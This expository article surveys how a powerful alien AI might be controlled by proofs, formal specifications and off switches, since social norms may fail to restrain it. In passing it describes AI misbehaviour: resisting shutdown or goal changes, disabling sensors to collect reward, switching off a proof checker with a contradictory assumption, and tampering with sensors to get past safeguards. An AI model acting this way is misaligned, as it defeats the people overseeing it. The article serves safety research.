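# Controlling a powerful alien AI without relying on norms: proofs, specifications and off switches

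## What social norms depend on, and why a powerful alien AI may escape them

A social norm is a shared rule of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of or punish anyone who breaks it. Norms of honesty, promise-keeping and fair dealing allow people with conflicting interests to live together without constant force. AI safety researchers ask what could restrain an AI much more powerful than its makers in a similar way. The problem is hardest for an alien AI, one whose goals and ways of thinking may be unlike those of people. Researchers who doubt that norms would restrain such a system have proposed technical safeguards instead, including mathematical proofs about its behaviour, checks on each of its actions and ways of shutting it down.

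### How norms work among people

In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough people in a population know of and prefer to follow on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (empirical expectations), and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they do not (normative expectations). She gives the example of a man who tells the truth without ever thinking about it. If asked whether he would still do so in a world of systematic liars, he may well find that he would stop, because honesty would put him at a disadvantage.

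Such rules matter most where people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. Suppose two people can each keep or break an agreement. If both keep it, each gets 3. If only one breaks it, the breaker gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both break it, each gets 1. Each person does better by breaking it whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both break it and get 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose there is a norm under which anyone who breaks the agreement while the other keeps it is detected with probability *p* and, if detected, loses *s*. Breaking it then gives 5 − *ps* on average, so when *ps* is greater than 2, each person does better by keeping the agreement if the other keeps it, but still does better by breaking it if the other breaks it. The norm has turned the dilemma into what Bicchieri calls a coordination game, where each person does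 best by matching the other, and the norm lasts only while each expects the other to comply.

By this arithmetic, a norm depends on three conditions. Somebody has to detect breaches, or *p* is close to zero, and the punishment has to hurt, or *s* is close to zero. Each side also has to need what the other provides. If cooperation brings one party only 1 instead of 3, its gain from cheating rises from 2 to 4, and the expected penalty must double to deter it. All three conditions depend on rough equality of power, because the wronged party or its allies must be able to watch, punish and withhold something of value.

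Mutual dependence may also help norms form. One hypothesis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) is that cooperative norms emerge in close-knit groups, where people interact repeatedly and can learn from each other's behaviour. People can sometimes escape a norm without breaking it by avoiding the interactions it governs. In a 1972 study of the Ik that the encyclopedia cites, Turnbull reported that starving hunter-gatherers hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share the catch.

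Norms also depend on human psychology. Kelly, Westra and Setman observe in *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* that humans tend to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their communities from an early age. People who have internalised a rule feel guilty when they break it, and this part of the penalty doesn't depend on anyone else finding out. The sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that successful internalisation made outside punishment unnecessary, but the evidence for so strong a view is poor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studies have repeatedly found people acting against their own stated normative beliefs, and what people think others expect of them often predicts their behaviour better. A shared psychology also helps punishment work, though even among humans, delayed or disproportionate punishment is often hard to understand and therefore ineffective.

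### Hume's weak creatures, and people in their place

David Hume considered what happens to such rules when power is very unequal in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). By justice he chiefly meant the rules of property and promises. He thought these rules exist because they are useful to people in their ordinary situation, where they favor themselves and their friends, are short of some goods, and can profit from fair dealing. In his view, the rules would lapse if that situation changed enough.

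One of Hume's cases is a species of rational creatures who live among people but are so weak that they "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought humanity would require people to treat them gently, but justice would place no restraint on anyone. Although they could reason, they would hold their possessions only by permission, and human compassion would be their only protection. *Hume on Resentment*, a commentary on the passage, points out that they can obey, give things up and resent their position, yet still have no part in the conventions that create rights and duties, because true society in Hume's sense requires rough equality.

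Hume thought history contained cases close to this. He wrote that Europeans, tempted by their superiority over the peoples of the Americas to imagine such a relation between them, threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Compassion, the fallback, failed even though both groups were human. In his other example, the weaker side could resist. Men were physically strong enough to keep women in subjection, but women could commonly break up the men's alliance because individual men wanted their company. A weaker party keeps some leverage as long as the stronger one wants something that only the weaker can give.

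If an AI were as powerful relative to people as Hume's people are to the creatures, rules of property between the two would be useless to the AI, and people would keep what they have only as long as it let them. Their only protection would be its compassion. Nobody can assume that an alien AI has compassion, as Hume could assume human beings do, because he knew their sympathies from experience.

Power and alienness therefore weaken norms in different ways. A powerful AI may conceal breaches, withstand punishment and, once it can secure its own electricity and hardware, do without human cooperation. In the terms of the example above, *p* and *s* fall while the net gain from cheating grows. Power alone does not change psychology, and a powerful being with ordinary human sympathies might still rule gently. Alienness removes guilt and fellow feeling. It also makes the effect of punishment hard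 to predict, because people know how disgrace or prison affects a person but not how either would affect a mind unlike theirs. Detection becomes harder too, because people infer one another's intentions largely by analogy with their own. People can still control a weak alien AI by physical means, as they do a wild animal, but norms fail to restrain an AI that is both powerful and alien.

Hume argued that beings who were each entirely self-sufficient would be incapable of justice, even if none was stronger than the rest. Intelligence by itself does not produce workable norms. Hume imagined a reasoner "unacquainted with human nature" who is asked to draw up rules of property, and who would naturally give the most to the most virtuous. Among people this rule would be ruinous, because merit is uncertain and everyone overrates their own.

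The premise that the AI is powerful can be taken too far. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (Elkus, 2019) compares much thinking about uncontrollable machines to horror fiction, in which people cannot understand the creature while it anticipates their every move. Nothing could stop a machine like that, so a technical safeguard makes sense only against an AI whose power has some bounds. But an AI does not have to be omnipotent to raise the worry about norms. Elkus also recounts the argument of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that a program can learn to outplay its own designer in any game where the legal moves are knowable, a clear criterion scores them, and the program can adjust its play to score higher.

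### Law, trade and learned conduct

The economist Robin Hanson does not accept that the social means of control fail. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he argues that people worry too much about the values of future machines. Someone choosing a country to retire to would care little about the inhabitants' answers to a survey of values and a great deal about whether they respected property. While machines are not vastly more capable than humans, he expects trade under a mutually acceptable law to keep the peace. Later, people could live as pensioners on their investments, provided that the machines use the same law among themselves as they use with people. In a second essay, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that the parties need very little in common. They must know what behaviour to expect from each other and be able to translate each other's languages. He thinks peace between strangers depends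 far more on commitments and on monitoring key acts than on sympathy.

This is an ingenious answer to Hume, because the force behind the law comes from machines restraining each other rather than from people, and the same law protects humans. However, it requires many machines of comparable strength, and a reader commenting on *Prefer Law to Values* warns of a single system that takes all power for itself. It also requires that the machines would lose something by denying humans the law's protection while keeping it for themselves. Hume's colonists denied others that protection without much difficulty. A separate reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, argues that even successful trade would be much worse than having an AI that wanted people to have what they want.

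In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein use game theory to develop a legal proposal. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems at least as capable as humans and at least as able to pursue long-term plans. Under present law, such a system would be its maker's property. A company whose AI shares forty per cent of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares eighty, and the AI would have reason to resist. In their model, this creates a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other first. Threatening the AI with legal penalties changes little because it already expects to be switched off, which leaves almost no further *s* (in the notation used earlier) to impose.

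They also argue that a right against arbitrary shutdown would not be enough on its own, because people could not credibly promise to honour it as AI systems grew more capable. They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs, as corporations do. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing time for its own goals. No court could enforce a contract against destroying the other side, because nobody would be left to sue. But billions of small bargains could restore dependence between people and AI systems by making continued peace worth more than victory.

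Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that this dependence could last even if AI systems become better than humans at every valuable task. People may still find work where they are least outclassed, because an AI's time is worth more elsewhere. This shows that trade can remain possible, but it does not guarantee any minimum price for human work. Hanson, writing about a different fear, remarks that most horses could not earn their keep once cars replaced them. An AI strong enough to take what people own would keep trading only if it found trade more valuable than taking. Salib and Goldstein do not present legal rights as a cure for every conflict. Such rights are therefore most promising for moderately powerful systems, which are their main focus.

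In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) challenge the word "alien". They observe that developers trained the leading systems of the time to imitate human language on a vast scale. Earlier safety researchers imagined a cleaning robot that somebody would have to teach, rule by rule, to throw away sweet wrappers and set aside lost telephones. A language model can already make this distinction and follow an instruction to behave as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues propose that AI should learn what is appropriate in each setting, as people do. They doubt that a society needs shared goals, and argue that societies stay together because they have ways of resolving conflict among members who continue to disagree.

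This is good evidence that present models, unlike Hume's uninstructed reasoner, are familiar with human norms. It is weaker evidence that norms restrain them. Bicchieri's definition treats knowing a rule and preferring to follow it as separate conditions, and imitating human writing plainly meets the first. Salib and Goldstein cite evaluations in which existing models, all trained on human text, resisted attempts to change their goals. The contrast that Leibo and colleagues draw between imitation and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward for results, is also dated, because developers now apply a great deal of reinforcement learning on top of imitation. It is not yet known how alien future systems will be, and the case for technical safeguards is that they should hold even if those systems turn out to be very alien.

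### Utility functions, specifications and guarantees

Theorists often describe an agent's goals by a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 above are examples of such numbers. An agent that maximises expected utility considers the possible results of each action, multiplies each result's number by its probability, adds up the products and takes the action with the highest total. The numbers summarise the agent's choices, but they need not measure pleasure, and a real AI need not contain a list of them. This description suits an alien AI because it doesn't assume that the agent has a conscience or feels embarrassment. It also shows a hazard, which is that anything the function omits does not affect the agent's choice. Elkus mentions stories of robots that learned to collect their reward for finishing a job by disabling the sensors that would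 have shown more work to do.

A formal specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. For a factory robot, it might require that the arm move at no more than 0.25 metres per second whenever the nearest person is less than one metre away. This specification permits no trade-offs, whereas a utility function could let enough extra output outweigh some risk to a worker. Accurate records of distance and speed are enough to determine whether the robot met it, with no need for judgement. Many norms are hard to specify this way. Leibo and colleagues call a norm implicit when a community cannot put it into standard words, and give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation.

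A guarantee is a proved statement, or a proved upper limit on a probability, that holds only if its stated assumptions hold. An engineer might prove that a robot arm never breaks its speed rule, assuming that the sensor notices every person in time and that the brakes work as described. Another guarantee might limit the chance of a breach in a year to less than one in a million, assuming a certain rate of sensor failure. If dust blocks the sensor, the arm may hurt a worker even though the proof is correct. A guarantee depends on whether its assumptions match the world, whereas a norm depends on how the other party responds to disapproval. A capable AI may be able to change the world so that those assumptions no longer hold.

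### Prove it, constrain it, stop it

The three kinds of proposed safeguard are proofs, specifications and off switches, and each would replace a different function of norms. People learn to trust others through long experience of how they behave. Formal verification, which means proving that a mathematical model of a system meets a formal specification, would give people grounds to rely on a machine before they had that experience with it. Somebody would still have to write the specification, whereas norms can develop without a designer.

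Constraints would replace conscience and the fear of disapproval in restraining the AI at the moment of action. One such constraint is a shield, a component that blocks or replaces any proposed action that could break the specification. A shield doesn't depend on the AI feeling guilt, but it must correctly predict what each action will lead to, and the AI must have no way to bypass it.

Communities punish or exclude members who break their rules. For a powerful alien AI, shutdown would replace these measures. Some researchers try to design agents that accept shutdown, while others work on emergency mechanisms for halting a deployed system from outside. Punishment deters people because they would rather avoid it. The same preference in an AI undermines a shutdown safeguard, because an agent that would lose by being off has a reason to keep people from the switch.

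## What a formal proof about software establishes

Engineers developed formal verification for ordinary software, where the usual danger is an honest mistake. A proof is about how a program would run on a mathematical model of its machine, and a small separate program checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not just those somebody has tested.

### A short proof

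A program might compute the absolute value of a whole number *x* by setting a result *r* to −*x* if *x* is less than 0, and to *x* otherwise. Its specification would usually have a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which states what must be true when the program finishes. The programmer might set no precondition and choose *r* ≥ 0 as the postcondition.

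The proof works backwards from the postcondition, replacing *r* with the value the program assigned to it. If *x* is less than 0, the program assigned −*x*, so the statement to prove is −*x* ≥ 0, which follows from *x* < 0. Otherwise the program assigned *x*, and *x* ≥ 0 because this branch runs only when *x* is not less than 0.

This proof treats *x* as a mathematical integer, but many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can represent only those from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number has no positive counterpart in that range, so the program fails on it. A proof based on an accurate model of the machine would require the precondition *x* > −2,147,483,648. Tests with 5 and −5 would run every line of the program without revealing the fault.

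The postcondition is also too weak. A program that always sets *r* to 0 satisfies it, and a checker would rightly accept a proof of that. The programmer can rule out this program by also requiring that *r* equal either *x* or −*x*, but the first proof would not have shown that this requirement was missing.

Proofs about real programs are long and hard to find, but a computer can check them easily. Tools such as Dafny, and Verus for the Rust programming language, pass most of the work to automatic solvers. In proof assistants such as Isabelle, Coq and Lean, a person or an AI writes out the steps of the proof. The result can serve as a proof certificate, a record of a proof that a small, trusted program can check independently.

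### Code from an author nobody trusts

If the checker is sound, it does not matter who wrote the proof. Necula and Lee used this fact in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) to let an operating-system kernel, which runs with full privileges, accept programs from untrusted sources. Necula developed the method further in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

The user of the code first publishes a safety policy that lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each. The author then writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy. The user works out from the delivered code which statement needs proof, then runs a simple checker to confirm that the author has proved it. After that, the program can run any number of times without further checks.

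An author gains nothing by attaching the proof of a different program, because the user derives the statement to be proved from the code that will actually run. Necula notes that most tampering with the code or the proof makes the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. A digital signature is weaker protection because it shows only who wrote a program, and even trusted people make errors or act maliciously.

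A proof could therefore show that a program obeys a policy even if nobody trusts its author, such as an alien AI with no sense of guilt or fear of punishment. The user still has to trust the checker and the policy. In Necula's main example, the policy requires a routine that adds up a list of numbers to read only the memory it is allowed to read and to return an integer. A routine could meet both requirements and still return the wrong total. The proof covers only the program, so an AI that has submitted a harmless program could still do harm in other ways.

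### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program of substantial size is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel reduced to the bare minimum. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a proof covering about 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof is 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 for each verified line. It took about 20 person-years, 9 for tools and libraries and 11 for the proof work specific to the kernel. Designing, writing and testing the kernel took about two and a half person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, puts the total for design, documentation, implementation and verification at about 25 person-years.

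The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. At the top, an abstract specification states what the kernel does, for example that it may run any program that is ready. A more detailed specification sets an order of priority, and the C code implements that order. The team proved that every step the C code can take corresponds to a step that the abstract specification permits. Their model lets the programs running on the kernel do anything, so the result also covers malicious ones. This property is attractive in a container for an untrusted AI.

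While proving that the C code matched the detailed specification, Klein and colleagues found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also turned up in testing, early use or automated analysis. But changing the code took a lot of new proof work, including about a person-year for one new feature that altered less than 5 per cent of the code.

The original proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the hardware, the assembly code, the 1,200 lines that start the kernel and the compiler, which translates C into machine code, all worked correctly. On some types of processor, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including that devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing, so one program may still be able to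 infer another's secrets from how long an operation takes. The proofs also do not cover memory errors caused by cosmic rays.

seL4's developers report that nobody has found a case where the verified code fails to meet its specification since they completed the proof in 2009. They also report finding small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel over the same period. Researchers outside the project found a similar pattern in other systems.

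### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, but none in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers agree with one another, despite searching for more than eight months. In a year's sample of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the two groups directly because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users.

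Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can deliver a message twice. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old. In Verdi, a user could hide extra commands inside a single request.

Three more bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early, so if the underlying prover crashed, the tool reported success for any program, even one that asserted something false.

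The last two were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that prevents it from carrying out a repeated request twice, and the altered system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover this. Either way, the proof did not guarantee this protection to users who expected it.

Three prototypes are a small sample, but the study also explains why the verified parts did so well. A verified component can violate its intended properties only if a mistake in the program matches a mistake in the specification or the verifier, which rarely happens by accident. A hostile author, however, could look for a gap in the specification or the verifier and write a program to exploit it, so the protection is weaker against a capable AI than against a careless programmer. This is a reason to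 prefer a very small checker. Klein and colleagues estimate that an independent checker for Isabelle proofs would need only a few hundred lines of code.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification has remained rare because proofs take so much skilled labour, but language models are quickly reducing the amount needed. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in *A benchmark for vericoding*. For each task, the model received a formal specification and had to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. They assembled 12,504 specifications and usually allowed five attempts per task. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compares proof languages more fairly because it sets the same 77 classical algorithms in each.

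| Proof language | Solved by at least one model, Bursuc and colleagues | Best single model, Bursuc and colleagues | Best result, *AlgoVeri* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% | 24.7% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% | 7.8% |

Dafny's solver does much of the proving, while Verus requires the author to deal with machine details such as numbers that grow too large to store. Lean needs the proof spelled out, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics. They also tested models on 782 existing Dafny programs that needed only proofs. The best result on these programs rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent for a single model a little over a year later, when the models together reached 96 per cent.

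In early tests that asked models to write code, specifications and proofs, the proofs were the hardest part. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports, for example, that on *VERINA*, a set of 189 Lean tasks, OpenAI's model o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3 per cent, but completed proofs for only 4.9 per cent.

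By mid-2026, models could handle much harder proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 statements to prove in Coq and let it choose its approach. It proved every one without expert help, including all 318 in a library called reglang, where earlier language-model provers had proved only about one in eight.

Building a large verified program from scratch remained harder. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, asked AI agents to write the code and the Lean proofs for 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent completed 27 projects, but on the hardest it proved none of the specifications. Agents tended to work on each specification separately when they needed to build up intermediate results that the proofs could share. These limits may not last, since *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World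 Code Verification* (2026) reports that several established tests of formal reasoning are nearly saturated.

These proofs are all about code that a person can read line by line. They establish nothing about the neural network that wrote it, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.

### What remains hard when proofs are cheap

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) studied 500 real faults and feature requests from open-source Python projects, each described in ordinary English. They found that about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's repairs that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85 to 95 per cent. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56 per cent of its specifications passed an audit. Most of those that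 failed constrained only part of the required behaviour, as the postcondition *r* ≥ 0 did.

Proofs have become easier to produce partly because a program can check them. A model can try thousands of proofs and learn from the error messages, and the checker shows for certain when one succeeds. No such checker exists for specifications, because what people intend the software to do is in their heads or in loose prose. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, no formal guarantee can establish that a specification matches that intention.

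Weak specifications are also easier to satisfy, which helps an author whose only aim is to pass the check. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent badly translated. Some models had also tried to switch off the checker, for example by adding a contradictory assumption, from which anything can be proved. The researchers could block that trick automatically, but they had to find weak specifications by hand.

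Machines can help find some errors in specifications. Ye and colleagues allowed agents to submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs cannot reveal a missing requirement, because a program can still satisfy an incomplete specification. Ma and colleagues looked for omissions by deliberately breaking correct programs and checking whether the broken versions still met the specification. This method finds an omission only if one of the chosen changes exposes it.

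The assumptions need separate checking too. In *SWE-Proof*, the Lean proofs are about a translation of the Python code and rely on simplified descriptions of the functions the code calls. Ma and colleagues checked the translations and descriptions against the real code by running them on many generated inputs and having other AI models look for counterexamples. The guarantee therefore depends partly on the kind of testing that formal verification was meant to improve on.

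Even if an AI could write all 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof in an afternoon, people would still have to read the 4,900-line abstract specification and decide whether it describes the kernel they want. They would also have to check by other means whether the hardware behaves as modeled.

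## Writing down what counts as safe

The specification for the seL4 kernel had to describe one program with a definite job. A specification for a powerful AI would also have to describe which effects on the world are acceptable. Engineers can set acceptable limits for a physical quantity such as the pressure in a tank, but "does no serious harm" is much harder to turn into a formula. Researchers have tried to define harm mathematically, to work out how much damage an incomplete objective can do, and to design agents that stay fairly safe even with such an objective.

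### A rule for a pressure valve

Engineers often write requirements about timing in temporal logic. This adds symbols to ordinary logic, such as G for "at every moment from now on" and F for "at some moment from now on". Numbers after a symbol limit the period in seconds. If *p* is the pressure in bar, the rule that a valve must open within 2 seconds whenever the pressure exceeds 8 bar is:

G(*p* > 8 → F[0,2] *open*)

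A computer can check this rule against a record of the tank, or try to prove that a model of the controller always satisfies it. But a valve that opens for a tenth of a second and shuts again also satisfies the rule, because F requires the valve to be open at only one moment. To require the valve to stay open for ten seconds, the engineer would have to write F[0,2] G[0,10] *open*.

The controller also has no direct access to *p*. It receives a reading *r* from a sensor, so the rule it follows is G(*r* > 8 → F[0,2] *open*). If the sensor sticks at 6 bar, the controller can obey this rule while the tank bursts. An engineer can address this by assuming that the reading never differs from the pressure by more than 0.3 bar. Any pressure above 8 then gives a reading above 7.7, so the original rule about *p* holds if the valve opens within 2 seconds whenever *r* exceeds 7.7.

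This guarantee, like the one for the robot arm, fails if the sensor fails, and an AI that gained from keeping the valve shut could tamper with the sensor.

### Two definitions of harm

No sensor measures harm, because harm depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent alive, but treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered without it.

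Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action, which in this case is no treatment. If *U*(*a*) is a person's utility after the action and *U*(*d*) is what it would have been after the default, then:

expected harm = average of max(0, *U*(*d*) − *U*(*a*))

The formula counts only cases where the action leaves somebody worse off, so benefits to other patients cannot cancel the harm. Survival is worth 1 and death 0. Treatment 1 causes no harm. Half of the patients given treatment 2 would have survived without it, and it kills a fifth of those, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that subtracts some multiple of expected harm from expected utility will choose treatment 1.

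Richens and colleagues also prove a limit on objectives that depend only on the action, its circumstances and its outcome, as almost all objectives in machine learning do. For any such objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that the agent does needless harm, even if it retrains. The proof assumes that no action's worst outcome is better than another action's best outcome, and that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default. It does not show how likely such a change is. Measuring harm can still have a large practical benefit. In the paper's model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the treatment's effect.

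Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms somebody if two conditions hold:

- The outcome leaves the person below the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have led to something even worse. The default level separates harming people from failing to help them. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in a country where they don't.

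The two definitions also treat causes differently. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits him. A simple comparison finds no harm, because he would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues let some facts stay fixed while the cause changes. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

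Richens and colleagues describe two cases that are hard to judge with any single formula. In the first, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, which stops Eve from taking both. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots Bob to give him a painless death. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob in the first case but not in the second. Yet if Bob's best result is scored 2, the middle one 1 and the worst 0, the same equations describe both cases. Bob gets 1 because Alice acted, and would have got 0 if she had done nothing.

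Richens and colleagues reach different verdicts by asking a different question in each case. They ignore the theft's effect on Eve and find a harm of 2 − 1 = 1, but they include the shooting's effect on her and find no harm. If the default level is 2, the definition of Beckers and colleagues gives the same verdict both times: Alice harms Bob but does not strictly harm him. A lower default for a man facing torture would clear Alice of the shooting. Both approaches require someone to make a moral judgement before the formula can give the intuitive answer.

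Whether an action counts as harm also depends on the choice of model. Beckers and colleagues consider a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its driver, to avoid a worse crash. The car did not strictly harm him if its only alternative was to do nothing, but it did if it could have alerted him and he would then have avoided both crashes. They see this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly what people disagree about. The flexibility is less reassuring if the AI being judged builds the model or chooses the default.

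Each group has also found problem cases for the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them does no harm even when the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues would choose no treatment as the default in that case. They object that the definition from Beckers and colleagues counts actions as harmful too readily. In their example, an officer leaves a drowning soldier in a river and a sniper shoots the soldier. A second sniper would have shot him if the officer had attempted a rescue. If we hold fixed the fact that the second sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him, even though the soldier would have died either way.

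Formal limits on harm are more practical in narrow tasks. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with software that helps experts make predictions. Harm occurs only when an expert who would have been right without the software gets the answer wrong when using it. Designers can look for settings that keep expected harm below a limit they choose. This task has an obvious default, the expert working alone, and a correct answer to every question, but most things a powerful AI might do have neither.

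### What happens when the objective leaves something out

Designers who cannot write down everything they want usually give the agent a proxy, a measurable stand-in. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study proxies that include only some of the things people value. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward the system only for the first two. The example represents limited attention by capping the sum of the squares of the four scores at 100.

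Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and cannot fall below zero. As the system moves attention towards revenue and engagement, the total may rise as high as 20, with every score at 5. The proxy is only 10 at that point and can still increase, so the system continues until the first two scores are about 7.1 and the others are zero. The proxy and the total are then both about 14.1, so the total is lower than at the start. People who checked only the early results would have concluded that the proxy worked well.

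In this example, the floor of zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimisation eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, however bad. People must prefer more of every attribute, and resources must be limited, so that the agent eventually has to give up some of one attribute to gain more of another. The agent must push the proxy towards its highest possible value. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must become impossible or undesirable, as happens, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing returns relative to its cost. Finally, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall low enough to bring utility below the given level.

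They also prove that two changes would help. If the agent leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But the agent would then have to protect things nobody has listed for it. Alternatively, people could regularly revise the proxy so that it always contains what they care about most at the time. This works only if the agent wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not obstruct the revisions. A much more powerful AI might meet none of these conditions.

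In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if one policy, or way of behaving, can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it.

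This safety disappears if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic gives 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the bedroom nine times out of ten, gives 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank them all equally. This holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions where the reward depends only on the current state and action, even if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy.

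If an agent has a finite set of policies and at least two of them lead to different behaviour, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Limiting what the agent can do may therefore be more realistic than perfecting its reward.

A hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, and the definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would give solving climate change a low score. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces worse results than some base policy, such as typical human driving. An imperfect proxy can still be useful by this standard.

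*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy for a proxy reward corrected by its method scores at least as high on the true reward as the reference policy. This guarantee is valuable if the reference policy is already acceptable, but it does not ensure any improvement.

Another 2025 paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, shows that a small error in a proxy may be enough to keep an agent from its real goal. The agent passes through an intermediate state, a means, on the way to the goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1,000 but is followed by about 1,000 steps of waiting, so the average reward is about 1 per step. If the proxy is correct except that it also gives a reward of 50 for every step spent at the means, the agent gets the most reward by staying there forever and never reaching the goal, even though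 the error is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal. People often value money, information and influence as means, so rewards learned from people's judgements could easily contain errors of this kind.

### Penalising large effects

An agent might do less damage under a faulty objective if it avoided large changes of any kind. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes measuring an action's impact by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Breaking expensive equipment, for example, makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

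For each of these auxiliary goals, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued that goal. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The agent then maximises *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*). *R* is the reward for its task, *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and Scale can be the total of the *Q* values after doing nothing.

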